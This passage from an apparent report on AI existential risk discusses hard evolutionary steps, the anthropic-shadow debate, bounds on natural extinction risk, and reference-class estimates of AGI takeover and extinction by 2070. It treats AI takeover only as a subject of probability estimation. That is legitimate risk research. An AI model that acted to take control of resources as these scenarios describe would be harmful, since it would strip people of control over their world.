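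- If it usually takes much less time than a star lasts, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth.
- If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, that is a strange coincidence, because evolution and the burning of stars are separate processes.
- If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce observers. On the rare planets that do, observers arrive before the star's time is up, and probably late.

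Carter chose the third. His argument relies on an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved in time have anyone to ask the question.

He explained the long wait with *hard steps*, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

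Suppose that *n* hard steps happen to fit within a habitable period *T*. Each step is about equally likely to come at any moment, so the steps behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and all the pieces have the same average length. The last piece is the time left after the final step:

expected time left = *T* ÷ (*n* + 1)

If *T* is 5.5 billion years and there are five steps, the expected time left is 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.9 billion years.

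By the same reasoning, the number of hard steps is roughly the time already taken divided by the time left. Graham and colleagues measure the time taken from 4.4 billion years ago, which gives four or five steps if one billion years are left, but only two or three if 1.86 billion are left. Carter estimated one or two steps in 1983 and later raised his estimate to five or six, because newer climate models predicted a shorter future for the Earth. The count can't be precise because it comes from the history of a single planet.

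### What would have to evolve again

If humans alone died out, bacteria, complex cells, plants and animals would remain, and perhaps even the great apes. A new technological species might then require just one more hard evolutionary step, but it would require more if the catastrophe had also destroyed other kinds of life.

The formula for a second industrial revolution also applies here. A step with a mean wait of *m* years has a 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*) chance of happening within *t* years. The table uses the five popular candidates and sets *t* to one billion years. Where several steps remain, they have to happen in order, and each has the same mean wait.

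| What survives | Steps left | Mean wait of 1 billion years | Mean wait of 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except humans | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| No animals, but other complex cells | 2 | 26% | 0.5% |
| Only bacteria and similar simple cells | 3 | 8% | 0.015% |
| No life at all | 5 | 0.4% | About 1 in 13 million |

The chance that intelligence would arise again therefore depends heavily on the state of the biosphere. A disease that killed only people would leave far better prospects than machines that stripped the land and seas before they failed. The chance depends just as much on the mean wait. If that were a trillion years, even the figure in the first row would fall to 0.1%.

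### The case that intelligence is rare

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate those waits from the dates of the transitions on Earth. Their prior gave equal probability to each order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and ten billion billion years. They then updated this prior on the dates, allowing for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every transition succeeded.

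In the version with three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), the prior probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence was 27%. Taking the dates of the transitions into account reduced this to 0.2%. There was then about a 94% probability that the chance was less than one in a trillion.

A transition that took a billion years probably doesn't have a mean wait of a few million, so the dates rule out very short waits. They can't rule out very long ones, because observers on a lucky planet would see similar dates whether the mean wait was a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion. The result therefore depends on how long a wait the prior allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have to assume that no transition has a mean wait above about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability to a planet like Earth having a better than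 10% chance of producing intelligent life, and they see no good reason to assume that.

Their conclusion is about a new planet that has to complete the whole sequence. That could be nearly impossible because life or complex cells almost never arise, while the step from apes to engineers is fairly easy. Intelligence would then be extremely rare in the universe but could still evolve again on Earth.

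There are separate reasons to think the last step is hard. The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out that only one of roughly 50 billion species on Earth had developed high intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered that there may be many routes to intelligence, which together could give it a good chance of arising even if each route is very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that language may have needed a particular combination of genes that gave no advantage separately, though they note that other researchers think language evolved gradually.

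### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. The candidate steps look improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but the researchers suggest two other explanations for that. Other lineages may have made the same transition and then died out without leaving evidence, or the first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available food and space, so that no other could follow.

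If humans are unique because they keep competitors out, as the second explanation holds, their disappearance would remove an obstacle to similar intelligence arising again. Crows use tools and octopuses solve problems, so many of the ingredients of human intelligence exist in other animals. Neanderthals may have had most of these ingredients, and modern humans may have driven Neanderthals to extinction.

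Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for why humans evolved so late. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. The air has reliably contained that much only since about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Humans might therefore have evolved fairly soon after it became possible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this objection. They assumed that intelligence was impossible until vertebrates lived on land, about 340 million years ago. This made faster evolution look more likely, but they still assigned more than 60% probability to a chance below one in a trillion. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They propose checking whether the candidate transitions happened only once and what conditions each needed.

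Their argument is a good reason not to treat the human step as nearly impossible, but it doesn't show that the step is easy. Fires have been able to burn reliably for about 400 million years, and only one species is known to have built an industry in that time. If that wait is typical, there is about a 92% chance that another would appear in the next billion years. But one success is very weak evidence of what is typical, because if there had been none, nobody would be here to estimate the wait.

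### What a later species could find

The claim that humans were the first industrial species is hard to check. Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether geologists could detect an earlier industrial civilisation. They strongly doubt that one existed, but the same question bears on what another species might learn about humans.

It probably wouldn't find cities, because they cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface and the oldest large area of exposed land, in the Negev Desert, is only about 1.8 million years old. Fossils are just as unreliable. Palaeontologists have found only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons from all the dinosaurs that ever lived, so a species that existed only as long as humans have so far might leave none. Schmidt and Frank think there would be little chance of finding objects or human fossils after about four million years.

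Chemical traces would last much longer. The whole industrial age would probably appear as a layer of sea-floor sediment a few centimetres thick. It would contain unusual amounts of metals such as lead and chromium, and show a shift in carbon isotopes from burning coal and oil. Fossils above and below it would show that many large mammals had vanished while rats and cats had spread around the world.

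Most of these signs could have natural causes. About 56 million years ago, a sudden release of carbon warmed the planet by 5°C to 7°C and left many similar marks. Plastics and synthetic chemicals would be better evidence of industry, if they lasted. Plutonium-244 would also be better evidence, because it has a half-life of about 81 million years and no known natural source except exploding stars. But a detectable layer of it would probably require a large nuclear war. The Earth's crust also recycles the sea floor, so no ocean sediment older than about 170 million years remains.

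A later species might also find fuel. Schmidt and Frank note that sudden warming can deplete the oceans of oxygen, so that dead plankton and other organic matter pile up on the sea floor and eventually turn into new oil and gas. Unlike human survivors of a collapse, a species that evolved many millions of years later could have new deposits, some created by human-caused warming. Its geologists might work out that an industrial society had existed and ended abruptly, but they could not tell from the layer Schmidt and Frank describe that AI was the cause.

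## What our own survival tells us about the risk

Humans can never find geological evidence of their own extinction, though a later species could. Some researchers think this makes the past look safer than it was, and that people who judge danger by the historical record will therefore be too optimistic.

The argument also comes up in debates about AI. Ryan Briggs answered warnings about AI by pointing out that people have often predicted the end of the world and, as far as anyone knows, have always been wrong. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, replies that nobody would be alive to notice a correct prediction. If that reply is sound, a long run of failed predictions gives us no reason to feel safer.

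### The anthropic shadow

An *observation selection effect* is a distortion in evidence that arises because some outcomes leave fewer observers than others, or none at all. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives an everyday example. Someone repeatedly chooses at random between two queues, one twice as slow as the other. She joins each equally often but spends two-thirds of her waiting time in the slow one. If she judged queues by a typical moment of waiting, she would think that most of them were slow.

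In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argued that historical frequencies systematically understate the likelihood of any hazard that can wipe out observers. For events nobody could survive, they thought people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Their main example comes from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, an earlier paper by one of them (Ćirković, 2007). Suppose that the probability of an eruption at least as large as that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, is *P* = 0.5 in any million years, and that humanity or its ancestors would survive one with probability *Q* = 0.1.

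Now imagine 1,000 planets like this. On 500 of them there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and observers survive on only 50. So 550 planets still have observers, and just 50 of those have an eruption in their past. In general, the share of surviving histories that contain an eruption is:

*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 1/11

The true probability is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. The table keeps *P* at 0.5.

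| Chance of surviving an eruption | Surviving histories with an eruption | True probability divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| Zero | None | Infinite |

Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that people who use their own planet's past to estimate a danger should expect the estimate to be too low, and much too low for the worst dangers.

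### Thomas's rebuttal

The most thorough reply is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a working paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies the conclusion. The calculation shows what record to expect if you already know how often eruptions happen, but geologists know the record and want to find the rate.

Thomas imagines a long series of generations on Earth, with the same chance of an eruption before each one. Jack belongs to a late generation. He knows how deadly eruptions are and can count how many have happened, but he doesn't know how likely they are. Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack should simply trust the frequency he observes. His argument has three parts:

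- The fact that life has lasted so long is evidence that eruptions are rare.
- Given that life has lasted so long, the observed frequency is evidence for a rate higher than that frequency.
- These two effects cancel out.

To see how the cancellation works, suppose Jack thinks the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/11 or 1/2. Life survives 10% of eruptions, as before. He finds one eruption in the last 11 periods.

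| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | The low rate, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% | The high rate, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | The low rate, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among planets where life survives, a history with one eruption in 11 periods is more typical of the high rate. But at the high rate, life would hardly ever have survived for 11 periods, and this is far stronger evidence against the high rate than the eruption history is for it.

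The final odds of 72 to 1 are exactly what Jack would get if he ignored survival and treated the eruptions as tosses of a biased coin. There was one eruption, and the chance of living through it was 10% whichever rate is correct. So once he has counted the eruptions, knowing that life survived doesn't change the odds.

Thomas makes the same point with a man who tosses a coin repeatedly to find out whether it is fair. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it never barks. The silence suggests there were few heads. Once the man has counted the heads, though, the silence gives him no further information about the coin.

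Thomas thinks his opponents are guilty of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes this mistake if she declares a patient healthy after a negative result from a good test, forgetting that the patient was almost certain to have the disease before the test was done. Similarly, someone who corrects the eruption rate upwards has forgotten that long survival had already made a high rate very improbable. Thomas admits that he finds the exact position of Ćirković and his colleagues unclear.

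Even with the cancellation, a short record is unreliable. The original example covers a single period, and nobody could estimate a coin's bias from one toss. Estimates can also still be inexact. If no eruption is survivable, Jack will always find a frequency of zero, though the true rate is probably a little higher. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row is in the same position, and should still conclude that heads is very unlikely.

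### The fishing net and the Martian

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from an analogy. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish, because she couldn't have caught any. Jack couldn't have found a fatal eruption in Earth's past either, so it seems his record should be just as uninformative.

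Thomas replies that Sarah has two pieces of evidence, the size of the holes in her net and the size of the fish she caught. Once she knows about the holes, she learns nothing more about small fish from the catch. She learns nothing about the pond from the holes either, but only because we assume she would have used the same net anywhere. If someone had instead designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be strong evidence that it had no small fish, even though she still couldn't have caught one.

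Jack is in the same position as Sarah with the specially designed net. He also has two pieces of evidence: his generation exists, and there were no fatal eruptions before it. The second follows from the first, so it adds nothing. But the existence of his generation is evidence about eruptions, because it would have been much less likely if fatal eruptions were common.

The same distinction applies to survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because he went looking for people who had lived that long. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be very good evidence.

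Thomas introduces Jill to find out which kind of case Jack's is. She lives on Mars, which has had as many generations as Earth but no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth and learns everything Jack knows about its eruptions. She would have existed even if life on Earth had ended, so she could have discovered a fatal eruption there. This means no part of Earth's history is in shadow for her, and she can clearly treat its long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

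Jack and Jill can share almost all their evidence. Both know how eruptions work, how many there have been, and that each of them exists. The only evidence they can't share is his knowledge that he is Jack and hers that she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this should matter. Before either of them knew which one they were, being Jack and being Jill would have been equally likely whatever the eruption rate, so finding out gives them no information about the rate, and Jack should trust the record if Jill should.

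### What your own existence is evidence for

This comparison shows that Jack and Jill should agree, but they could still both be wrong to reason about an eruption as they would about a coin toss. Unlike a normal coin toss, an eruption can change how many people ever live. Whether that matters depends on what people can infer from the fact that they exist.

Suppose the world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100, and you don't know which person you are. You then learn that you are Jacob. You had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the small world, but only 1 in 100 in the large one, so learning this favours the small world by 10 to 1. By the same reasoning, learning who you are could make you think that disasters which reduce the number of people are more likely than the physical evidence suggests.

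The *self-indication assumption* cancels this effect by counting your own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. There are ten times as many ways for you to exist in the large world, so your existence favours it by 10 to 1, which restores the original even odds. Under the rival *self-sampling assumption*, your existence alone doesn't favour the larger world, and you reason only as if you were a random member of whatever population there is.

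Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that self-indication gives wrong answers when a container is selected first and an observer is then selected from within it. If you tip a small jar and a large jar of nuts into one bowl and take a nut at random, it probably came from the large jar. If you instead choose a jar at random and then take a nut from it, both jars are equally likely. Nobody knows which procedure, if either, resembles coming into existence.

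Thomas thinks that people who know the chance of an event should normally use that chance as their probability, without first settling what they should believe if they had no idea who they were. He considers this principle far more secure than any view on that question. He acknowledges that this is probably the most disputable step in his argument, but it is hard to reject, because without it even the probability of a coin landing heads could depend on how many people would be born as a result.

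The shadow does return under one combination of assumptions. Suppose the universe contains so many planets that some are bound to be lucky, and that you should think of yourself as a random pick from the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as you. Somebody in your position was then certain to exist however common eruptions are, so survival would no longer be evidence that they are rare, and only the upward correction would be left. But such a narrow group is difficult to justify. If it also includes people who lived earlier, a high eruption rate makes it unlikely that you would live so late, and survival is again evidence that eruptions are rare.

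The *doomsday argument* uses similar reasoning to predict the future. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, assumes that people have no reason to think they were born especially early or late among all the humans who will ever live. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, there is an even chance that the final total will be below 200 billion, and a 99% chance that it will be below 10 trillion. Simpson puts the resulting risk of a global catastrophe at 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century. The most common reply uses the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for a long future because a long future contains more people. This cancels the pessimistic conclusion. Simpson objects that everyone who reasoned this way would think they lived unusually early, which can't be true of most of them. He also claims that his own version works whether or not one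 accepts the self-indication assumption.

The dispute also affects the previous section's estimate that intelligent life is rare. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would treat the existence of observers on Earth as evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily.

### Defences of the shadow

In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, one reader made much the same objection to the shadow as Thomas. The reader argued that the rate of catastrophes affects whether we exist only through the number that happen, so anyone who already knows that number learns nothing more about the rate from being alive. The reader compared this to tossing a coin and painting a blue tile red after some of the heads. Another reader replied that somebody could have seen a red tile, but nobody can observe their own absence.

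That difference is real, but it isn't enough to support the defence. Suppose 10% of the parachutes in one crate fail and 90% of those in another do, and you don't know which crate is which. You choose a crate at random, jump with one of its parachutes and land safely. You could not have lived to observe the other result. If you could learn nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to prefer either crate for your next jump. Yet people who stay with the same crate survive the second jump 82% of the time, compared with 18% for those who switch.

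Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors offer a more developed defence in *A Pin and a Balloon*, written two years before Thomas's paper. They imagine a catastrophe that sterilises half of all Earth-like planets every 100 million years. The chance that the Earth would have escaped for its 4.5 billion years is about 1 in 35 trillion. If it had been that lucky, it could expect only about another 100 million years. Turchin notes that this is still a very long time for a civilisation, and that even enormous past luck would shorten the Earth's expected future by only one or two orders of magnitude.

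But the Earth's survival also counts against this hypothesis, by the same odds of 35 trillion to 1, compared with one in which no such catastrophe happens. Turchin discusses a version of this reply based on the self-indication assumption. He accepts that it is strong against extreme claims, such as a universe that destroys its planets every 10,000 years, but argues that a weaker anthropic shadow remains.

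One of his reasons is that dangerous planets may greatly outnumber safe ones. Suppose there are 10,000 planets where life has a 1% chance of lasting and 10 where it is certain to last. Observers will appear on about 100 of the dangerous planets and all 10 safe ones, so most observers will owe their existence to luck.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that survival is uninformative. Before we account for survival, a planet is 1,000 times as likely to be dangerous as safe. Afterwards it is only 10 times as likely, so survival has moved the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. The remaining danger comes from the assumed ratio of dangerous to safe planets. Turchin concedes that there are no data on this ratio, although he cites computer simulations in which most planets that stayed habitable needed some luck. If astronomers found that most Earth-like planets were dangerous, we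 would have good reason to worry, but this would be ordinary evidence about planets, and Jill on Mars would have to worry about the Earth just as much.

Turchin also suggests that some hazards might be unavoidable on any planet that produces intelligence. Asteroids and comets may have given the Earth its Moon and some of its water, so perhaps every inhabited planet has to be in the path of large impacts. This could be true, and Jack should consider it when he decides which rates are plausible. Thomas's result holds only if Jack starts with an open mind about the rate. Like the numbers of safe and dangerous planets, Turchin's suggestion affects Jack's prior, not the reliability of the record.

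Turchin's most interesting claim is that the Earth's climate could be fragile, like an overinflated balloon that may hold for some time if nobody touches it but will burst if pricked. For example, the sudden warming about 56 million years ago might have had a 99% chance of making the planet uninhabitable. People would never know, because any planet where that happened would have nobody alive to study it.

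Like other arguments from the anthropic shadow, this one fails because our survival is evidence about the risk. The Earth was 100 times as likely to survive if the warming was harmless as if it had a 99% chance of causing disaster. But Turchin adds that people are now releasing carbon dioxide faster than nature did, and that the amount of methane under the sea may be different now. These are much better reasons for caution. The Earth could be vulnerable to conditions it has not yet survived, and this would be true even for observers on another planet, whose existence did not depend on the Earth's survival.

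### How low the natural risk is

Several researchers have tried to calculate limits on natural extinction risk that would hold even if the shadow were real. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, examined whether a physical event might destroy the Earth. Some people feared that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, could create a black hole or a particle that turned ordinary matter into an exotic form. Another worry was *vacuum decay*, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

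The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom thought this proved nothing, because observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived. They looked instead for evidence that didn't depend on anyone's survival. If black holes often consumed planets, some of the other planets in the solar system should be missing, but they are all still there.

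Vacuum decay was harder to rule out, since it would arrive at the speed of light and give no warning. To estimate how rare it must be, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If planets were destroyed frequently, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They calculated that the average time between such catastrophes in any one place is more than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. They also cited an estimate that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. The yearly risk from accelerators would then be below one in a trillion.

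Thomas objects that this method takes the existence of observers for granted and so throws away useful evidence. The region around the Earth has lasted about 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If we treat that fact like any other evidence, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the average time between catastrophes is more than about 4.5 billion years. So the attempt to correct for the shadow made the universe look nearly twice as dangerous as the evidence allows.

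In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) studied all natural causes of human extinction together, including unknown ones, and assumed that the risk is the same every year. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, they would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million.

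| Length of the record | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving it | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (an older fossil in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

In her study of recovery, Rodriguez used a risk of 1 in 870,000 for natural disasters, which matches the most optimistic of these limits. That figure is an upper limit, so the real risk could be much lower.

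Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall then tested whether the shadow could have distorted their limits. People may need a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case anyone able to study the question would necessarily find a long past. They modelled this possibility in four ways. If the ability to make scientific observations depends on a single lucky step, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. At a very high extinction rate, the few populations that took the step before dying out would nearly all have taken it early, so their scientists would find a shorter past than humans do.

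The correction becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed amount of time to develop, with practically no chance of starting early. The three researchers consider this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Turchin replies that their definition of an observer is too broad. He would count only people who understand this kind of argument, and such people have existed for about fifty years. If he is right, there were no early observers, and the reassuring results of the first three models don't apply.

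Thomas argues that no correction was necessary, because surviving long enough to become observers is itself evidence that the risk is low. The three researchers take that survival as given and ask what a 200,000-year record adds. If science took exactly 200,000 years to develop and had only just begun, the record would count for nothing under their corrected formula. When Thomas includes all the evidence, he gets the original limits back. He and the three researchers therefore agree about the figures but disagree about whether the shadow could ever have changed them.

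Other evidence doesn't depend on human survival. Mammal species typically last far longer than the limits require, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Archaeologists have also found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption, which inspired the original example of the shadow, and most great apes show no genetic sign of a population crash at the time. This counts against a speculative theory, mentioned by Ćirković, that the eruption left only about 1,000 people alive. If humanity had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, other species should have suffered more than they did.

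### A hazard that is only years old

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall say their limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. The record covers asteroids, volcanoes and ancient diseases, but not nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI. They illustrate the difference with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one in a thousand nuclear wars ended in human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes.

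Thomas's argument therefore removes one reason for pessimism about AI but gives little reason for optimism. Briggs's critics can't dismiss the failed prophecies merely because nobody would have survived a correct one. But most of those prophecies were about gods, so their failure is weak evidence about the risk from AI.

The record for AI is far too short to be reassuring. By the same standard that limits natural risk to 1 in 87,000 a year, surviving the first five years of a new hazard would rule out only a yearly risk above about 37%. That calculation also assumes the hazard stays constant, but developers keep replacing their AI systems with more capable ones.

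## Estimating an outcome that has no past cases

The 37% limit on the yearly risk, after five years without a catastrophe, is the risk at which such a quiet record would still have a 10% chance. Statisticians more often use 5%, which raises the limit to:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45, or 45%

Almost nobody thinks the yearly risk is as high as 45%, so ruling that figure out resolves almost no disagreement. The record is also weak evidence for choosing among lower figures. Five years without a catastrophe are only about three times as likely if the yearly risk is one in a billion as if it is 20%.

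To get an estimate rather than an upper limit, we have to add a prior. Two are common when there is little other evidence. Laplace's rule starts by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* years without an event, the estimated chance of one in the next year is then 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to risks close to 0 or 100%, which makes the estimate 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1).

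| Years without an event | 95% upper limit | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14% | 8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With no events to count, the numerator in each fraction comes entirely from the prior, and with so short a record, the choice of prior decides the answer. A longer record makes both estimates smaller but never makes them agree, and after 500 years one is still twice the other. Neither prior contains any information about AI, so they would give the same 14% or 8% for any event that had not happened in five years of records. Someone who started from a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and held to it as firmly as if it came from a thousand years of records, would estimate 1 in 1,005 after the same five years.

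### Which past cases to count

A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting probability. Car insurers use one when they price a policy based on the accidents of similar drivers. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried the method on superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo people at most kinds of thinking.

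He collected past events that the arrival of AGI might resemble. Where he could, he measured how often such events led to extinction and what share of the available resources the newcomer took. These are his weighted averages for a period of fifty years:

| Past cases | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
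| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Governments and companies | | 20% |

Some of these are loose substitutes. Faulty products don't cause extinction, so he counts serious defects, such as those that lead to car recalls. For inventions, the right-hand figure is the chance that a major one transforms society. For AI so far, it is a rough forecast of how much of the economy AI could automate.

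The left-hand figure for inventions comes from the same zero-event calculation. Freitas-Groff counted past inventions that might have seemed threatening, none of which killed everyone, and applied the Jeffreys prior. His results range from 0.6%, which corresponds to about 81 past cases, to 6.3%, which corresponds to about seven. Grouping individual inventions into a few broad categories therefore raises the estimated risk from the next one about tenfold.

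Taking all the classes together, he puts the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He expects AGI to control between 5% and 60% of the resources that people control now. If control is that much more likely than extinction, the most likely aftermath would be people living in a world that machines partly or largely run.

The gap between Freitas-Groff's estimates for control and extinction comes from the cases he chose. Governments and companies control a great deal without killing the people they govern or employ, which raises the average for control. Asteroids large enough to kill everyone are very rare, which lowers the average for extinction. But there is no gap in the class he trusts most, the arrival of a more capable species, since humans took much of the land and wiped out many of the animals on it. The two ranges also measure different things.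 A figure of 20% for control could mean that AI is certain to hold a fifth of the world's resources, which would not be a takeover as defined in this report.

Even within one class, the answer depends on where its edges are. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the figure is 50%. But other apes and monkeys are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has caused an extinction. He therefore also divides the human figure by the number of species in each wider group:

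| Newcomers counted | Average share of megafauna species lost |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| All 8 great apes | 6.3% |
| All 450 primates | 0.11% |

To choose a row, we would need to know whether AGI would affect humans as humans affected mammoths, or as gorillas affect the species around them, which is most of what people disagree about. The estimate also depends on which species we compare humans to. Humans are large and slow to breed, like the animals that died out, but they are also as widespread as rats, which thrived.

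The method of averaging also changes the result. An ordinary average of his fifty-year extinction figures is about 4%, while a geometric average, which gives very small numbers much more influence, is about 0.03%.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise makes clear what someone has to believe to reach a high or low figure. The second point is the better one, because anyone who starts above 10% is relying heavily on what humans did to other animals, and can defend or give up that comparison. He describes the work as rough and full of judgement calls, and wants people to adjust his numbers in light of other arguments.

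A more obvious reference class is the harm AI has already done. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that there are too few recorded deaths from AI to establish a trend. A trend line would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, not the systems people are worried about.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

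Some estimates come from theory rather than past cases. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, for example, revived the fear that an accelerator could create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Although that figure may well follow from the physics, the chance that physicists have made a mistake somewhere is far larger.

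Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what to do about this. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also has to include the cases where the argument is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that a report puts a risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a hundred. The first term is then about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the report. (Ord and his colleagues use one in a thousand for the risk if the argument is flawed, which gives just over one in a million.)

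One in a thousand is not too high a guess for how often experts go wrong. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. An argument can also fail in its background theory or in the model that applies the theory to the case. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

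Every argument has some chance of being flawed, but a second, independent argument can make a low estimate much more reassuring. If each of two such arguments has a one in a thousand chance of failing, both fail only one time in a million. In the example above, a second argument would lower the total from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. Two calculations that share a mistaken theory are not independent and would fail together.

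Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind such an estimate is wrong, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the total drops to about 92%.

An argument about AI risk has far more than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but has an even chance of being wrong. If the risk in that case is 0.1%, the total risk is about 0.05%. If it is 10%, the total is about 5%. Nearly all of the total comes from a guess about the risk if the argument is wrong, and the argument provides no basis for that guess.

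### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should ignore these estimates. They don't object to them as an academic exercise, or as a guide for private companies. But a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download, owes the public an explanation that reasonable people could accept. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

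- **From past cases.** Narayanan and Kapoor think none of the proposed reference classes helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.
- **From a theory.** This works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.
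- **From personal judgement.** Without cases or a theory, they say, a probability is a feeling "dressed up" as a number.

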